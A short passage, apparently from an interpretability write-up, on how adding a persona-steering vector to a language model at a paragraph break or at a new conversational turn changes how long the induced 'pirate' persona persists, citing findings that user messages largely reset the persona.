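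**At a paragraph break**, the model has that choice immediately. Vitenko tested this directly, though with a habit of reasoning rather than a persona. Adding a vector at a single break made doubt about four times as common at the start of the next paragraph. A persona push at a break should therefore have more effect than one in mid-sentence, but less than the same push at the first token, because the model has already written a paragraph as the Assistant, which is evidence against the pirate persona. How long the effect would last beyond the next paragraph is unknown.

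**A new turn** could mean that the push starts with the model's next reply or that it ended in the previous one. The first case is much like a push at the first token, except that any earlier replies in the Assistant's voice now work against it. In the second case, the push's effect has to last through the user's message, and Lu and colleagues found that user messages largely determine the persona's position anew. If the user asks how often to descale the kettle, the pirate persona will probably fade.
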